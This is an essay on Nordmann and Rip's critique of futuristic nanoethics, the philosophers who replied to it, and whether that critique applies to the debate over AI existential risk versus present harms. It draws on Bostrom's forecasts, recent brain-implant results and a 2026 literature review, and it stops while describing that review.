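# Nordmann and Rip's critique of speculative nanoethics and its use in the dispute over AI existential risk and present harms

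## What Nordmann and Rip argued, and the nanotechnology debate they answered

Speculative ethics is the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's term for ethical debate that treats a merely possible technological future as if it were coming, and then endorses or condemns it. The term comes from a dispute over nanotechnology in the 2000s. In *Mind the gap revisited*, a two-page commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) argued that the ethics of nanotechnology had become too futuristic and was neglecting developments already under way. The commentary condensed Nordmann's longer 2007 paper, "If and Then".

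Later writers have applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. They object that work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) neglects present harms, such as discrimination, wrongful arrest or fraud caused by AI systems already in use. Others have defended this work. These arguments tend to combine the claim that a feared future is too implausible to guide action with the claim that attention to it comes at the expense of present problems, though either claim could be true without the other.

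### Nanotechnology, the products and the visions

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and nanotechnology usually means work on matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres across. Kjølberg (2010), in *The notion of ‘responsible development’ in new approaches to governance of nanosciences*, lists colour, conductivity, reactivity and melting point among the properties of a material that may change at that size, partly because of quantum effects and partly because small particles have a large surface area relative to their volume. Manufacturers had used these changes in transparent sunscreens, stain-resistant clothing and antibacterial kitchenware, and according to one inventory, about a thousand nanotechnology products were on the consumer market by 2010. Researchers were also making quick progress with tiny sensors and imaging techniques.

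The word "nanotechnology" also covered much more ambitious ideas. In the 1980s Eric Drexler described molecular manufacturing, the building of objects by placing atoms precisely. Enthusiasts imagined a factory the size of a microwave oven that turns raw material into laptops, and machines that repair cells and delay ageing, in the boldest versions indefinitely. Pessimists imagined machines that copy themselves without limit and consume the biosphere, the "gray goo" scenario. Some US science officials also spoke of combining nanotechnology with biology, computing and the study of the mind in ways that would remake human beings. Implants that read thoughts are another example of these ideas.

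Nanotechnology funding went overwhelmingly to materials. Adam Keiper reported in his 2007 New Atlantis essay, *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, that the US government was spending around $1.4 billion a year through its National Nanotechnology Initiative and had funded no research on molecular manufacturing. A tiny group of researchers pursued that idea through technical analysis and computer models of devices that did not exist.

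### The first gap and the growth of nanoethics

In 2003 Anisa Mnyusiwalla, Abdallah Daar and Peter Singer of the University of Toronto (not the philosopher Peter Singer) published a paper under the motto "mind the gap", arguing that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind its rapidly advancing science. According to Ferrari (2010), in *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics*, they searched databases for literature on nanotechnology from 1985 to September 2002 and screened the results for the keywords "ethics" and "social implications". They found little serious work. They warned that only closing the gap immediately would avoid a moratorium on the use of nanomaterials. A moratorium was a real possibility because the campaigning organisation ETC Group was demanding one.

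Governments had their own reasons to listen. They had recently faced public opposition to genetically modified food, and critics said the ethics research that accompanied biotechnology had arrived too late and changed too little. With nanotechnology, they could start early. The US Congress required part of the federal nanotechnology budget to go to centres studying "societal, ethical, and environmental concerns", including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence beyond human capacity. By 2009, Nordmann and Rip could point to a dedicated journal, *NanoEthics*, at least ten monographs and collected volumes, more than 100 papers and reports, and a wide variety of networks and projects.

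Keiper doubted that nanoethics amounted to a discipline. Bioethics, he argued in The New Atlantis, had applied old methods to existing medical practice, whereas much of nanoethics concerned the hypothetical effects of technologies that might prove impossible. On facts, he objected that writers moved from current laboratory work to the dreams of futurists and skipped the uncertainties in between. He argued that what people imagine may be impossible, may never happen, or may happen quite differently from the forecast. On politics, he questioned how anyone could arrange arms control for weapons that did not yet exist. He also complained that nanoethicists took their values ready-made from opinion surveys or the slogans of the day and would not ask which human goods were worth defending. He wanted nanoethics to ask larger questions about values, whereas Nordmann and Rip, two years later, wanted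 it to ask more specific questions.

### The commentary of 2009

Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany, had coordinated a European Union report on converging technologies. Rip worked on science, technology and policy at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. He was also closely involved in the research programmes of the university's nanotechnology institute (Nanowerk, *Ethical discussions concerning nanotechnology are often too futuristic*, 2009).

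Nordmann and Rip start from the 2003 warning and agree that ethicists had answered it. But they argue that a new gap had opened because "most nanoethics is too futuristic", dwelling on things like thought-reading devices and neglecting incremental developments that mattered more ethically.

Part of their explanation is that promoters gain from speculative ethics. When philosophers discuss the ethics of a technology, they lend credibility to its power and promise. A promoter who predicts that nanotechnology will transform the human species therefore has good reason to welcome a debate on whether it should, and Nordmann and Rip say the most visionary promoters were the first to call for one. The other part is that speculation attracts ethicists, because moral philosophy has always used thought experiments and hypothetical cases. Nordmann and Rip accept that ethics requires some speculation,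 but they object when readers mistake discussion of a hypothetical case for discussion of an actual development. They add that social scientists run the same risk when they show the public dramatic visions of the future to get interesting answers. Funders and promoters wanted nanoethics, which created a "market" for it, and ethicists had met the demand with an "over-supply of speculative ethics".

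Speculative nanoethics typically relied on the if-and-then argument, which starts with a possible technology and ends with a consequence said to need attention now. Defenders such as the philosopher Rebecca Roache held that reflection on profound changes should begin as early as possible. Fritz Allhoff, Patrick Lin, James Moor and John Weckert, who edited the 2007 collection *Nanoethics*, had argued that advanced nanotechnology might be a remote possibility, but that its scenarios were disruptive enough to "merit consideration", and that raising an irrelevant concern was less harmful than being unprepared.

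Nordmann and Rip answer that this leaves out the opportunity cost, which is what people give up when they spend limited attention, money or time on one question instead of another. According to the physicist Richard Jones in Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, Nordmann had already told a working group on human enhancement that ethical concern is "a scarce resource".

The editors weigh the effort wasted on worrying about something that never happens against the harm of being unprepared if it does. If the worry produces only a few unnecessary articles, then even a small chance of a great upheaval outweighs that waste. Nordmann and Rip add to the waste the value of whatever the same people would otherwise have studied. This correction is sound, but it does not show which side of the comparison is greater. That would require some probability for the upheaval, some measure of the stakes, an idea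 of how much good the neglected work would have done, and evidence that people would in fact have done that work instead. Nordmann and Rip supply none of these. They write that there are "good reasons to think" that the loss is too great, and give two examples.

The first example is the brain implant. Nanoethicists took considerable interest in implants and mind–machine interfaces, and in the loss of privacy that would follow if machines could routinely read thoughts from brain activity. Nordmann and Rip think this scenario skips the main difficulties. Many brain functions have no simple location, and other regions may take over functions when an implant goes in, so nobody knew enough about brain and implant as one system to predict what the implant would do. Sensors and imaging had advanced rapidly, but thought-reading would also need similar advances in linguistics, cognitive psychology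 and neurophysiology, where progress tends to be much slower. Meanwhile, doctors were already treating Parkinson's disease with deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver current to the brain. The treatment can bring tremendous benefits, but it can also alter patients' moods and even their personalities. Nordmann and Rip say nanoethicists mostly overlooked this.

The second example comes from medicine. Promoters promised that nanotechnology would bring new diagnostic powers, and ethicists responded by worrying that doctors would be able to detect diseases they could not treat. Nordmann and Rip questioned whether such detection was coming at all. More data about a patient does not improve diagnosis until someone establishes a causal link between the data and a disease, and the difficulty of doing this with genetic data suggested to them that personalised medicine was many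 years away. Remote monitoring of patients was much nearer and likely to transform relations between doctor, patient and hospital, but it too had received relatively little attention.

Each example thus makes both of the claims that later became entangled in the AI debate. In the passages on brain plasticity and causal links, Nordmann and Rip argue that the vision is implausible, or at least premature. In those on deep-brain stimulation and remote monitoring, they argue that a nearer problem went without attention. They develop the first claim more fully. As evidence that deep-brain stimulation was neglected, the commentary cites one article, from 2008, which appeared in *NanoEthics* itself, so the field's own journal was at least open to work in this area. Others may also have studied what nanoethicists neglected. By 2018 the ethics of deep-brain stimulation had drawn a different criticism,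 when Gilbert and colleagues questioned whether ethicists had enough evidence for their claims about personality change. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, replied that the "bubble" needed deflating but not bursting. This exchange is little evidence about 2009, but it suggests that when one group of ethicists passes over a question, another may take it up, in which case the neglect does less harm than it appears to.

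Nordmann and Rip propose two strategies for closing the new gap. The first is for ethicists to help examine the quality of promises. What is physically possible is not always technically feasible, and what benefits an individual does not automatically benefit society, but scientists, journalists and policymakers had little incentive to check such claims or hold anyone to account for them. Nordmann and Rip suggest starting with how the media, university press offices and scientists represent the field. Nordmann had earlier made more concrete proposals, according to Soft Machines. He proposed an academy report on whether molecular manufacturing is a real possibility, and a committee of historians and statisticians to assess the futurist Ray Kurzweil's thesis of exponential technological growth. Both would have required some serious attention to remote futures, so it is hard to read the remedy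 as a call to ignore them. Nordmann and Rip also complain in their commentary that speculative visions were escaping "reality checks".

The other strategy is to talk about nanotechnologies in the plural. Speaking of nanotechnology in the singular encourages talk of a next industrial revolution, while antibacterial surfaces, smaller semiconductors, regenerative medicine and drug design each raise their own questions, which scientists can recognise and discuss. Several writers of the time drew this distinction. Ferrari cautions that the distinction is between two ways of framing the debate, not two areas of the field, because general visions and particular research programmes shape each other. An ethicist who considered only the separate technologies would miss this mutual influence.

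Nordmann and Rip end their commentary by warning of a "twofold danger": present developments go unquestioned because nobody is looking at them, and fears about the most futuristic visions cast a shadow over all ongoing research. The second danger is too much criticism of the wrong sort, rather than too little criticism. Nanowerk opened its announcement of the commentary with this second danger, warning that speculation could show technological developments in "an unnecessarily bad light".

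### Evidence for the over-supply

The word "most" matters because, as the philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald later observed, large parts of nanoethics were misguided if the diagnosis is right. The field therefore had either to reorient itself radically or to find good reasons for rejecting the charge. But Nordmann and Rip did not measure the over-supply. Their evidence for the new gap is the two examples and their own knowledge of the field, whereas the Toronto authors had at least run a keyword search to show that their gap existed.

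One way to test whether nanoethics was preoccupied with science fiction is to look at a survey that the commentary cites for the size of the literature. Kamilla Kjølberg and Fern Wickson (2007) read 244 papers, reports and book chapters on the social and ethical side of nanotechnology, published between 1994 and 2006. In Kjølberg's summary, 40% of the texts focused mainly on governance and about 60% dealt with it in some way. The other categories were public perception, science and philosophy. This attention to regulation and public engagement suggests that the field was not preoccupied with science fiction, but the survey sorted texts by topic and not by how distant the technology was. A paper on governance may well be about governing molecular manufacturing. The survey also stops three years before the commentary appeared.

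Ferrari's review of the debate raises more difficulty for the diagnosis. She found a strong tendency to treat risk, chiefly from nanoparticles, as the only issue that nanotechnology raised. She also described a report from the insurer Swiss Re that deliberately set visionary applications aside in favour of urgent and realistic ones. Her review gives no counts, and some of the risk arguments she covers concern human enhancement and molecular manufacturing. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the field mostly neglected present issues. A proper test would code each text by the maturity of the technology it discusses, which neither Ferrari nor Kjølberg and Wickson did.

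Neither of the commentary's examples concerns the toxicity of nanoparticles, the present-day issue that ethicists and regulators had taken up most widely. According to Kjølberg, toxicity testing was lacking. She cites an estimate that consumer products contained 190 different nanoparticles and that assessing their risks would cost between $249 million and $1.2 billion. Toxicologists would have to do this work regardless of what philosophers wrote about.

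## How possible futures come to be treated as certain, and how other ethicists replied

*If and Then* (Nordmann 2007), the paper behind the commentary, is mainly about human enhancement. Nordmann uses the term for technologies that would remove people's physical and mental limits and give them indefinite lifespans, new senses or greatly expanded intelligence. He criticises both advocates and opponents of enhancement for discussing these technologies as if they already existed.

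An if-and-then argument starts from the duties people would have if a technology existed and concludes that they have duties now, or at least a duty to start preparing. That conclusion also requires that the technology is likely to exist within some relevant period, which nobody has shown.

Nordmann's clearest example is immortality. He accepts as "true and perfectly legitimate" the statement that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounted to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that biomedical research can deliver immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder. The "if" now applies to the doubter's behaviour instead of the technology, and the success of the research is taken for granted. Nordmann quotes nobody who makes this accusation. The closest remark he cites is by Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against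 ageing, who sees no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. That remark equates two ways of saving lives but leaves open whether the second is achievable.

Nordmann objects that such arguments rest on credulity, waste ethical concern that current developments need, and raise unintelligible questions. Most of his paper is about credulity.

### How the "if" disappears

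Sometimes people drop the "if" from a prediction simply because others are discussing it. In 2006 *The Guardian* described a future of routine brain implants and memory enhancement, and assured readers that it was "anything but" far-fetched. In support, the article cited the fierce debate about such scenarios, and Nordmann notes that it did not draw on cognitive scientists or medical researchers. Other writers extend Moore's law, the regular growth in the power of computer chips, to technology as a whole, so that "if present trends continue" starts to sound like an assurance.

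A remote technology can also seem more certain when it is presented as a continuation of familiar ones. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan argued that agriculture, plumbing, clothes and transport are all attempts to transcend our nature. Nordmann calls this conflation, because plumbing made the world more manageable without changing people's bodily limits. He distinguishes enhancement effects on a body that remains limited, such as those of glasses, from the removal of the limits themselves. This distinction is not sharp. He groups vaccination with glasses, although a vaccine changes the body itself, sometimes for life, and he concedes in a footnote that his claim about all known technology will provoke counterexamples. But his case against Caplan does not require a sharp distinction, because the fact that people have always used tools is no evidence that a particular tool is coming.

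Another slide is from physical to technical possibility. A thing is physically possible if it does not contradict the laws of nature, and technically possible if humans can build it. The case for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future medicine will revive them, depends heavily on ignoring this difference. *Speculative Ethics*, a defence of Nordmann's position by King, Whitaker and Jones, quotes a cryonics advocate who describes medicine as changing "unhealthy" arrangements of atoms into healthy ones, which makes revival look like a matter of moving atoms around. The experimental evidence King and colleagues describe is weak. In the 1950s Audrey Smith revived some hamsters after 50 to 70 minutes at −5 °C, but even this limited success disappeared when she froze them for longer. Cryonicists can always answer that frozen people have time to wait for better science, so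 no present failure counts against their claim.

Nordmann's most contentious target is a 2006 paper by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord on status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things as they are. Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for people who oppose raising human intelligence. If they would also oppose lowering it, they seem to believe that intelligence is now at its best possible level, and unless they can say why, bias is the likely explanation. Nordmann calls this a false choice, because one can refuse to see a human being as a collection of adjustable parameters. He admits that this objection does not apply straightforwardly to a second test in the paper.

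He also accuses Bostrom and Ord of reversing the burden of proof. He argues that anyone who wants action on global warming has to produce evidence of the threat, whereas here the people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future have to justify themselves. He compares this to creationists who demand absolute proof of evolution and otherwise claim equal standing for their own doctrine. It seems right that those who claim public attention should bear the burden of proof, but the charge fits Bostrom and Ord badly. Their test is about whether enhancement would be good, and it puts the burden on those who say it would be bad. It does not address the claim that enhancement is not coming. The charge fits better where Bostrom, writing about machine intelligence, infers from uncertainty about a technology that it is important to consider it.

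### Imagining enhanced people

Nordmann's claim about intelligibility is that, however likely a change may be, we cannot, strictly speaking, imagine ourselves as something other than we are. A person can wish to play the piano like Glenn Gould, because practice and immersion are familiar ways of improving, but nobody has a standpoint from which to judge whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi. He argues that enthusiasts avoid this difficulty by dividing the person into functions and describing each with a comparative, such as "stronger" or "smarter".

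This argument may overstate how much people need to be able to imagine. People choose an education or parenthood without being able to picture who they will become, and those choices still make sense. The argument also concerns enhancement and has no bearing on extinction, which people can fear without imagining a better kind of human being or guessing at the values of future people.

### When concern about the future is legitimate

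Nordmann accepts some concerns about the future as legitimate, and climate change is his model case. The public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the warming trend was real or at least highly plausible, without assuming any new capability or scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow or stop it. One of his examples is the statement that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current trends continue. This is also a conditional about an alarming future, but people used it to ask whether the trend would continue and what could prevent it, and he says nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water.

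The test therefore allows much work on remote dangers, provided the work starts by asking whether the danger is real. It is less clear why ethicists should wait for the answer before considering the consequences. A coastal town deciding whether to pay to find out how fast the sea is rising, for example, should consider how bad a flood would be.

For his other test of whether an extrapolation is reasonable, Nordmann suggests that ethicists check whether it underlies research that somebody is now funding. If biomedical researchers treat cells as factories whose broken machinery they could repair, their programme already challenges how people understand themselves, and ethicists can question it without deciding whether the repairs will ever work. Molecular manufacturing, which had no US government funding, would have done poorly on this test. But funding shows that somebody finds a vision attractive,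 not that the vision is likely. The test also accepts reckless projects with large budgets and misses serious dangers that no programme is pursuing.

As in the commentary, Nordmann accepts thought experiments if nobody mistakes them for forecasts. Descartes learned something from imagining a demon that deceives us about everything we perceive, and he did not have to believe in it. Nordmann thinks we can also learn about ourselves by asking whether we would choose our own body and mind if we could choose any. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, is stricter. He argues that even in foundational moral philosophy, an extreme example is useful only if moral principles should hold in such circumstances, and philosophers have to justify that assumption. He finds unrealistic scenarios even harder to defend in applied ethics, where they can do harm by diverting attention from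 more urgent issues.

### Unlikely but severe outcomes

In 2008 Rebecca Roache disputed the inference that an outcome doesn't deserve our attention now if nobody has shown that it is likely. If an outcome would be bad enough, she argued, cost-benefit analysis favours preparing for it even when it is highly unlikely. To take an invented case, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million lives has the same expected loss as the certain loss of a thousand.

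This shows that ethicists should not consider only likely futures. It does not support the if-and-then argument, which includes no probability to use in the calculation. The calculation also requires a form of preparation that would reduce the loss. If the probability is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of a million, the result could be too.

Roache also argued that avoiding everything unacceptably speculative would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. She called speculation a red herring and said ethicists and scientists should focus on maximising what is most valuable, whether or not the issue is current or likely.

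King and colleagues begin from nearly the same principle, that a scarce resource should go where it brings the most benefit, but reach the opposite conclusion. Famine, exploitation and unequal health care are causing immense suffering now, so they think it unjust to devote moral reflection to imaginary problems. But their argument also counts against studying real problems that are less serious. Compared with famine, the ethics of a new sunscreen ingredient that people already use looks like a waste of time too. Their own best example of misplaced attention also concerns a real problem. They report that debate over stem cells has concentrated on the moral status of embryos and largely neglected informed consent, the exploitation of women and the ownership of cell lines. Scientists really were destroying embryos to obtain the cells, so these issues were neglected in favor of another present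 issue, not a speculative one.

In 1999 Francis Collins, who directed the US National Human Genome Research Institute, illustrated the future of genomic medicine by describing a visit to the doctor in 2010. A healthy 23-year-old would take a battery of genetic tests, and the doctor would prescribe preventive drugs based on the results. Medicine was nowhere near this by 2010. King and colleagues take the case as a warning that even modest speculation can mislead. They also treat it as an example of foreshortening, because Collins called for urgent ethical and regulatory work based on his forecast.

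Yet they also report that the Human Genome Project spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, including how employers and health insurers might use genetic information. They say this work helped produce appropriate guidelines and legislation, although the timescales were wrong, and they call genomic medicine "a beacon of hope" for speculative ethics. This example supports Roache's position more than theirs. A rule on how insurers may use a genetic test is useful whether or not the test leads to a tailored drug, so the preparation was useful even though that part of the forecast failed.

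### Other uses for speculation

Grunwald argues that speculation can be worthwhile without being applied ethics. All prospective ethics of technology relies on uncertain knowledge about consequences, so he thinks uncertainty alone cannot disqualify speculation. But he requires ethicists to first clarify what kind of knowledge a claim about the future contains. He assigns work on the most speculative claims to what he calls explorative philosophy, rather than applied ethics. In this work, ethicists interpret visions of the future, ask what they imply about human beings and examine what anyone can know about them. This concedes much of Nordmann's complaint, because explorative philosophy creates no duty to act as if a vision will come true. But it doesn't resolve the concern about ethicists' time, which explorative philosophy uses up just as speculative ethics does.

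Speculation may also help with present problems. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, draws on the development of environmental ethics and looks mainly at information and computing technologies. She suggests that speculative thinking can bring out critical values that people might otherwise ignore, open new ways of framing an issue, and allow people to ask questions they might not otherwise voice. None of these benefits requires the imagined technology to be likely, so they are compatible with what Nordmann says about thought experiments. But they do count against assuming that all time spent on speculation is taken from present problems. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, warned that applying one standard of impact to all of bioethics may inappropriately limit speculative work.

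### Checking expectations and making forecasts

Other ethicists accepted that the missing premise mattered and tried to supply it. Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, agree with Nordmann and Rip that ethicists had accepted technological promises too easily. But they think "reality checks" put too much weight on whether engineers can build the technology. People who promise a new technology usually also claim that it will be used in a certain way and that this will be good.

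Lucivero and colleagues use the example of a fertility chip under development at the University of Twente. The chip counts sperm cells by detecting the brief change in electrical resistance as each cell flows through a channel past electrodes. According to a press article, men would be able to test themselves privately at home and get the results from a gynaecologist. To assess feasibility, Lucivero and colleagues would send the ethicist into the laboratory, where researchers speak more openly about uncertainties than in public. The Twente researchers did not expect the chip to be accurate enough to replace decisive laboratory tests. To assess usability, the ethicist would work out what a man has to do at home, how often he must repeat the test and what the doctor does next, and then ask doctors, nurses and patients to comment on this description. As for desirability, some patients may want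 the freedom to skip the gynaecologist, while doctors may insist on judging the results themselves.

Lucivero and colleagues conclude that claims about feasibility tend to be too speculative, while claims about morality tend not to be speculative enough. Promoters assume that people will go on valuing privacy or health as they do now, although technology can change values, as the contraceptive pill helped change sexual morality. The method is good at exposing the assumptions behind a promise. It does not estimate how likely the promise is to come true, because they define a plausible claim as one that makes sense to a particular audience, and a false claim can make sense to an audience.

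Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, comes closer to supplying what the if-and-then argument lacks, although he does not discuss Nordmann. Anticipatory ethics is the attempt to identify a technology's ethical problems early enough to influence its design and use. Brey distinguishes two approaches. The generic approach considers only features that nearly every version of a technology will share. For example, any nuclear power station would produce radioactive waste, so people could debate the waste before anyone had settled on a design. The forecasting approach, which predicts particular devices and uses, covers more issues but is more often wrong.

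Brey prefers forecasting, with safeguards. In his method, engineers describe the technology itself, and ethicists then collect existing forecasts of devices and uses and submit them to panels that include historians, sociologists and marketing experts. He criticises an earlier European project, ETICA, for aggregating predictions without assessing them critically, which is close to Nordmann's complaint about credulity. He also objects to scenarios of moral change, which Swierstra and Boenink had helped develop, because they predict which controversies will arise, whereas he thinks ethicists should ask which ones ought to arise. He admits that forecasters using his own method will overlook many likely devices and that some of those they predict will never appear.

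### Nordmann's later paper on anticipation

Nordmann returned to these objections in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, a discussion paper that dates from the end of 2013 or later. He argues that people can prepare for the future without knowing what it will be like. Firefighters train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power plant, and learner drivers watch for a child running after a ball. These accidents can happen in the world as we know it, because versions of them have happened before. He calls this the future in a trivial sense. The future in a non-trivial sense is a world transformed by new technology, where people have different values. He says nobody can anticipate that world.

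Rising sea levels belong to the trivial future, since predicting them only extends present trends. Mind-reading machines would belong to the other kind. In Nordmann's view, so would catastrophic climate change, if the phrase means a new era of human history. He thinks we should act on the climate to sustain the world we have, and that we can do so without anticipating what would follow its collapse. He also suggests that focusing too much on the future can make us overlook the present, and offers fracking as an example. Policymakers and technology assessors expected the latest science to determine the future energy supply, so fracking, an old idea, surprised them. But this is an anecdote, and he gives no evidence that they would have noticed fracking if they had speculated less.

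Roache had defended thought experiments. Nordmann answers in the paper that a thought experiment is openly counterfactual, and that he criticises only reasoning that uses "what if" to prepare for real impacts. The political scientist David Guston had warned that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future may help perpetuate present injustices. Nordmann replies that we can still imagine other worlds and judge whether we would want them, as readers do with a utopia, without treating them as forecasts. He endorses Grunwald's proposal to study visions for what they reveal about the present. He also agrees with Lucivero and colleagues that morality changes with technology, but he takes this as a reason to stop anticipating, because we would otherwise be judging future people's lives by our own values.

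He does not answer Roache's argument about severe but unlikely outcomes. He writes that consequentialists can assess the likelihood only of consequences familiar from the known world, and he dismisses the wider version of their theory as conceptual confusion. If he is right, nobody can do her calculation for a radically new technology, but a risk that nobody can estimate may still be large. He also does not answer Brey's generic approach, which needs no picture of a transformed society. He asks about the track record of expert forecasting, a fair question to put to Brey, but gives no figures.

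The line between the two kinds of future is also hard to draw in advance. Nordmann lists the cloning of a sheep or a human being among the surprises that can happen in the world as we know it. Yet King and colleagues cite a 1984 paper as an example of scientists declaring mammal cloning impossible, and Dolly the sheep was born in 1996. Before then, ethicists could have debated cloning as an imagined world, but under Nordmann's distinction they could not have prepared for it until a sheep had been cloned.

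## Is AI existential risk speculative ethics in Nordmann's sense?

Nordmann briefly applied his critique to AI. His 2007 paper opens with five if-and-then arguments. One is that if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, we need to change criminal law to hold machines responsible, a proposal he attributes to the futurologist Ian Pearson and others. Later he criticises a passage by Nick Bostrom, who became one of the best-known writers on existential risk from AI, but neither this passage nor the argument about machines is about extinction.

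### Nordmann's reading of Bostrom

In a 2006 book chapter, Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, seems "at least as unwarranted" as the opposite assumption. He concluded that a scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could be false, and that it is important to consider that people may build intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann reads Bostrom as treating two outcomes as equally likely because neither is certain, and calls this an inference "from lack of certainty to equiprobability".

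Bostrom doesn't say this. He compares how well justified two assumptions are, not how probable they are. A person about to throw a die should assume neither that it will land on six nor that it won't, although the second is five times as likely. Nordmann then restates the argument more modestly, as the claim that being unsure whether something is impossible is reason enough to take it seriously. This is closer to what Bostrom wrote, but on its own it would be a bad argument, because we can rule out very little with certainty and nobody can attend to everything that remains.

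But Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, used almost the same passage to introduce other arguments for the 50-year possibility. He noted that cameras, speakers and robotic arms already existed. Estimates of the brain's processing power ranged from 100 million to 100 billion MIPS (millions of instructions per second), while the fastest supercomputer managed about 10 million. If speeds kept doubling every two years, he calculated, the best machine would pass the top of that range before 2019. Software was less certain. He suggested that researchers might copy the brain's learning methods, or that nanomachines might take a frozen brain apart and record every connection, and he allowed that there might be faster methods nobody had thought of. He concluded that greater-than-human machine intelligence within 50 years was a possibility that "merits serious attention".

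That conclusion has held up better than the routes he described. Today's leading systems learn from enormous amounts of text, and building them did not require scanning a brain. Bostrom was much less cautious about what would come after human-level AI. He predicted "with great confidence" that machines far more intelligent than people would follow, mainly because computers would keep getting faster and software would improve. Nordmann's complaint about extrapolating Moore's law applies better to this prediction than to the passage he chose.

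### The case against the singularity

In *Singular Simplicity*, an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Nordmann (2008) attacked the idea that exponential technological growth will lead to a "singularity", in which superintelligent machines perfect themselves and human minds live on in computers. He denied that technology was accelerating at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, felt he had seen much less change, apart from computing and the contraceptive pill. He attributed the steep rise in productivity since about 1750 to capitalism, and pointed out that chip makers themselves expected Moore's law to reach physical limits.

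These are reasonable objections to a general law of accelerating progress. They have little bearing on whether machines can become more intelligent than people, because rapid progress in one field would be enough for that. A reader made much the same point in a 2009 comment on the article. Nordmann's detailed examples are brain implants and blood tests, and he gives no separate argument about machine intelligence.

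### What happened to the brain-interface forecast

The implant example includes figures and a date, so we can check it. Nordmann quotes workshop minutes which record that paralysed people, by concentrating hard to select letters, could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006. According to the minutes, "a similar rate of progress" might bring the speed close to natural speech by 2020.

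Nordmann converts 40 bits into five letters, or 8 bits a letter. At that rate, speech at 150 five-letter words a minute requires 6,000 bits a minute. If the transmission speed had kept rising by the same amount each year (9.5 bits), it would have reached 173 bits a minute in 2020, which is about 4 words. If it had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would have reached the speed of speech around 2012 and some 36,000 words a minute by 2020. Neither trend gives the workshop's date. Doubling every two years, as in the slower version of Moore's law, comes close, with 128 words a minute in 2020, which supports Nordmann's suspicion that the workshop's minutes implicitly relied on Moore's law.

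He expected the forecast to fail because sending the bits took so much concentration that it was far more tedious than speaking. He thought scientists would need to know much more about how particular thoughts correspond to brain processes to overcome this, and he was not sure that centuries of trying to locate thoughts in the brain had made any progress.

The forecast did miss its date. Before 2020, people with implants were selecting letters on a screen, according to the 2025 review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. But in 2023 two research groups reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 160 in natural conversation. The 2026 review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* gives word error rates of 23.8% for the slower system, with a vocabulary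 of 125,000 words, and 25% for the faster one.

Accuracy then improved greatly. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with paralysis who used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present. He rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct, and when he repeated words shown on a screen, the system got more than 99% of them right. He averaged 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. The company Paradromics (2026) announced in September that the first user of its fully implanted device had talked with her grandchildren on the phone.

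The home user's speed is about a third of normal conversation, but roughly ten times what the straight line gives for 2026. Nordmann was right that the trend in spelling devices would not lead to speech. Researchers achieved speech by another method, which records activity in the part of the brain that controls the speech muscles while a person tries to talk. This method works without a theory of how thoughts relate to the brain, which is the knowledge Nordmann had identified as missing. An obstacle to one method is therefore weak evidence that a technology is far away, unless every other method faces it too.

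Researchers have also made some progress on the thought-reading that Nordmann and Rip considered too futuristic. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, decoded sentences in real time while participants only imagined saying them. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got between 26% and 54% of the words wrong. They also looked for inner speech that they had not asked for. The decoded numbers tended to rise while participants counted coloured shapes. When participants were asked to think of, for example, a favourite film quote, the output was largely gibberish.

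This is far from routine mind-reading, but a decoder trained only on attempted speech could pick up inner speech better than chance, so Kunz and colleagues developed safeguards. They trained one system to ignore inner speech and made another that stays locked until the user thinks of a keyword. Mental privacy had become a practical design problem 16 years after the commentary. Nordmann could reply that engineers working on a real device dealt with the problem, and that earlier speculation may not have helped them. In his 2007 paper, he writes of "the virtue of patience" in ethicists who wait for an issue to present itself.

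Judging him by this example alone would also be unfair. Molecular manufacturing, which some advocates thought achievable within 20 to 50 years, has not produced a desktop factory. Nobody has abolished ageing or moved a mind into a computer. A person who rejected all these visions in 2007 would have been right about most of them so far. But brain implants already worked then, if badly, and AI today is much more like them than like molecular manufacturing, which existed only in theory and computer models.

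### A review of 81 papers on AI risk

The most direct application of the if-and-then critique to AI is *AI going rogue?* by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). On 27 September 2024, they searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for papers that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". The search returned 233 results, or 188 after duplicates were removed. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each one.

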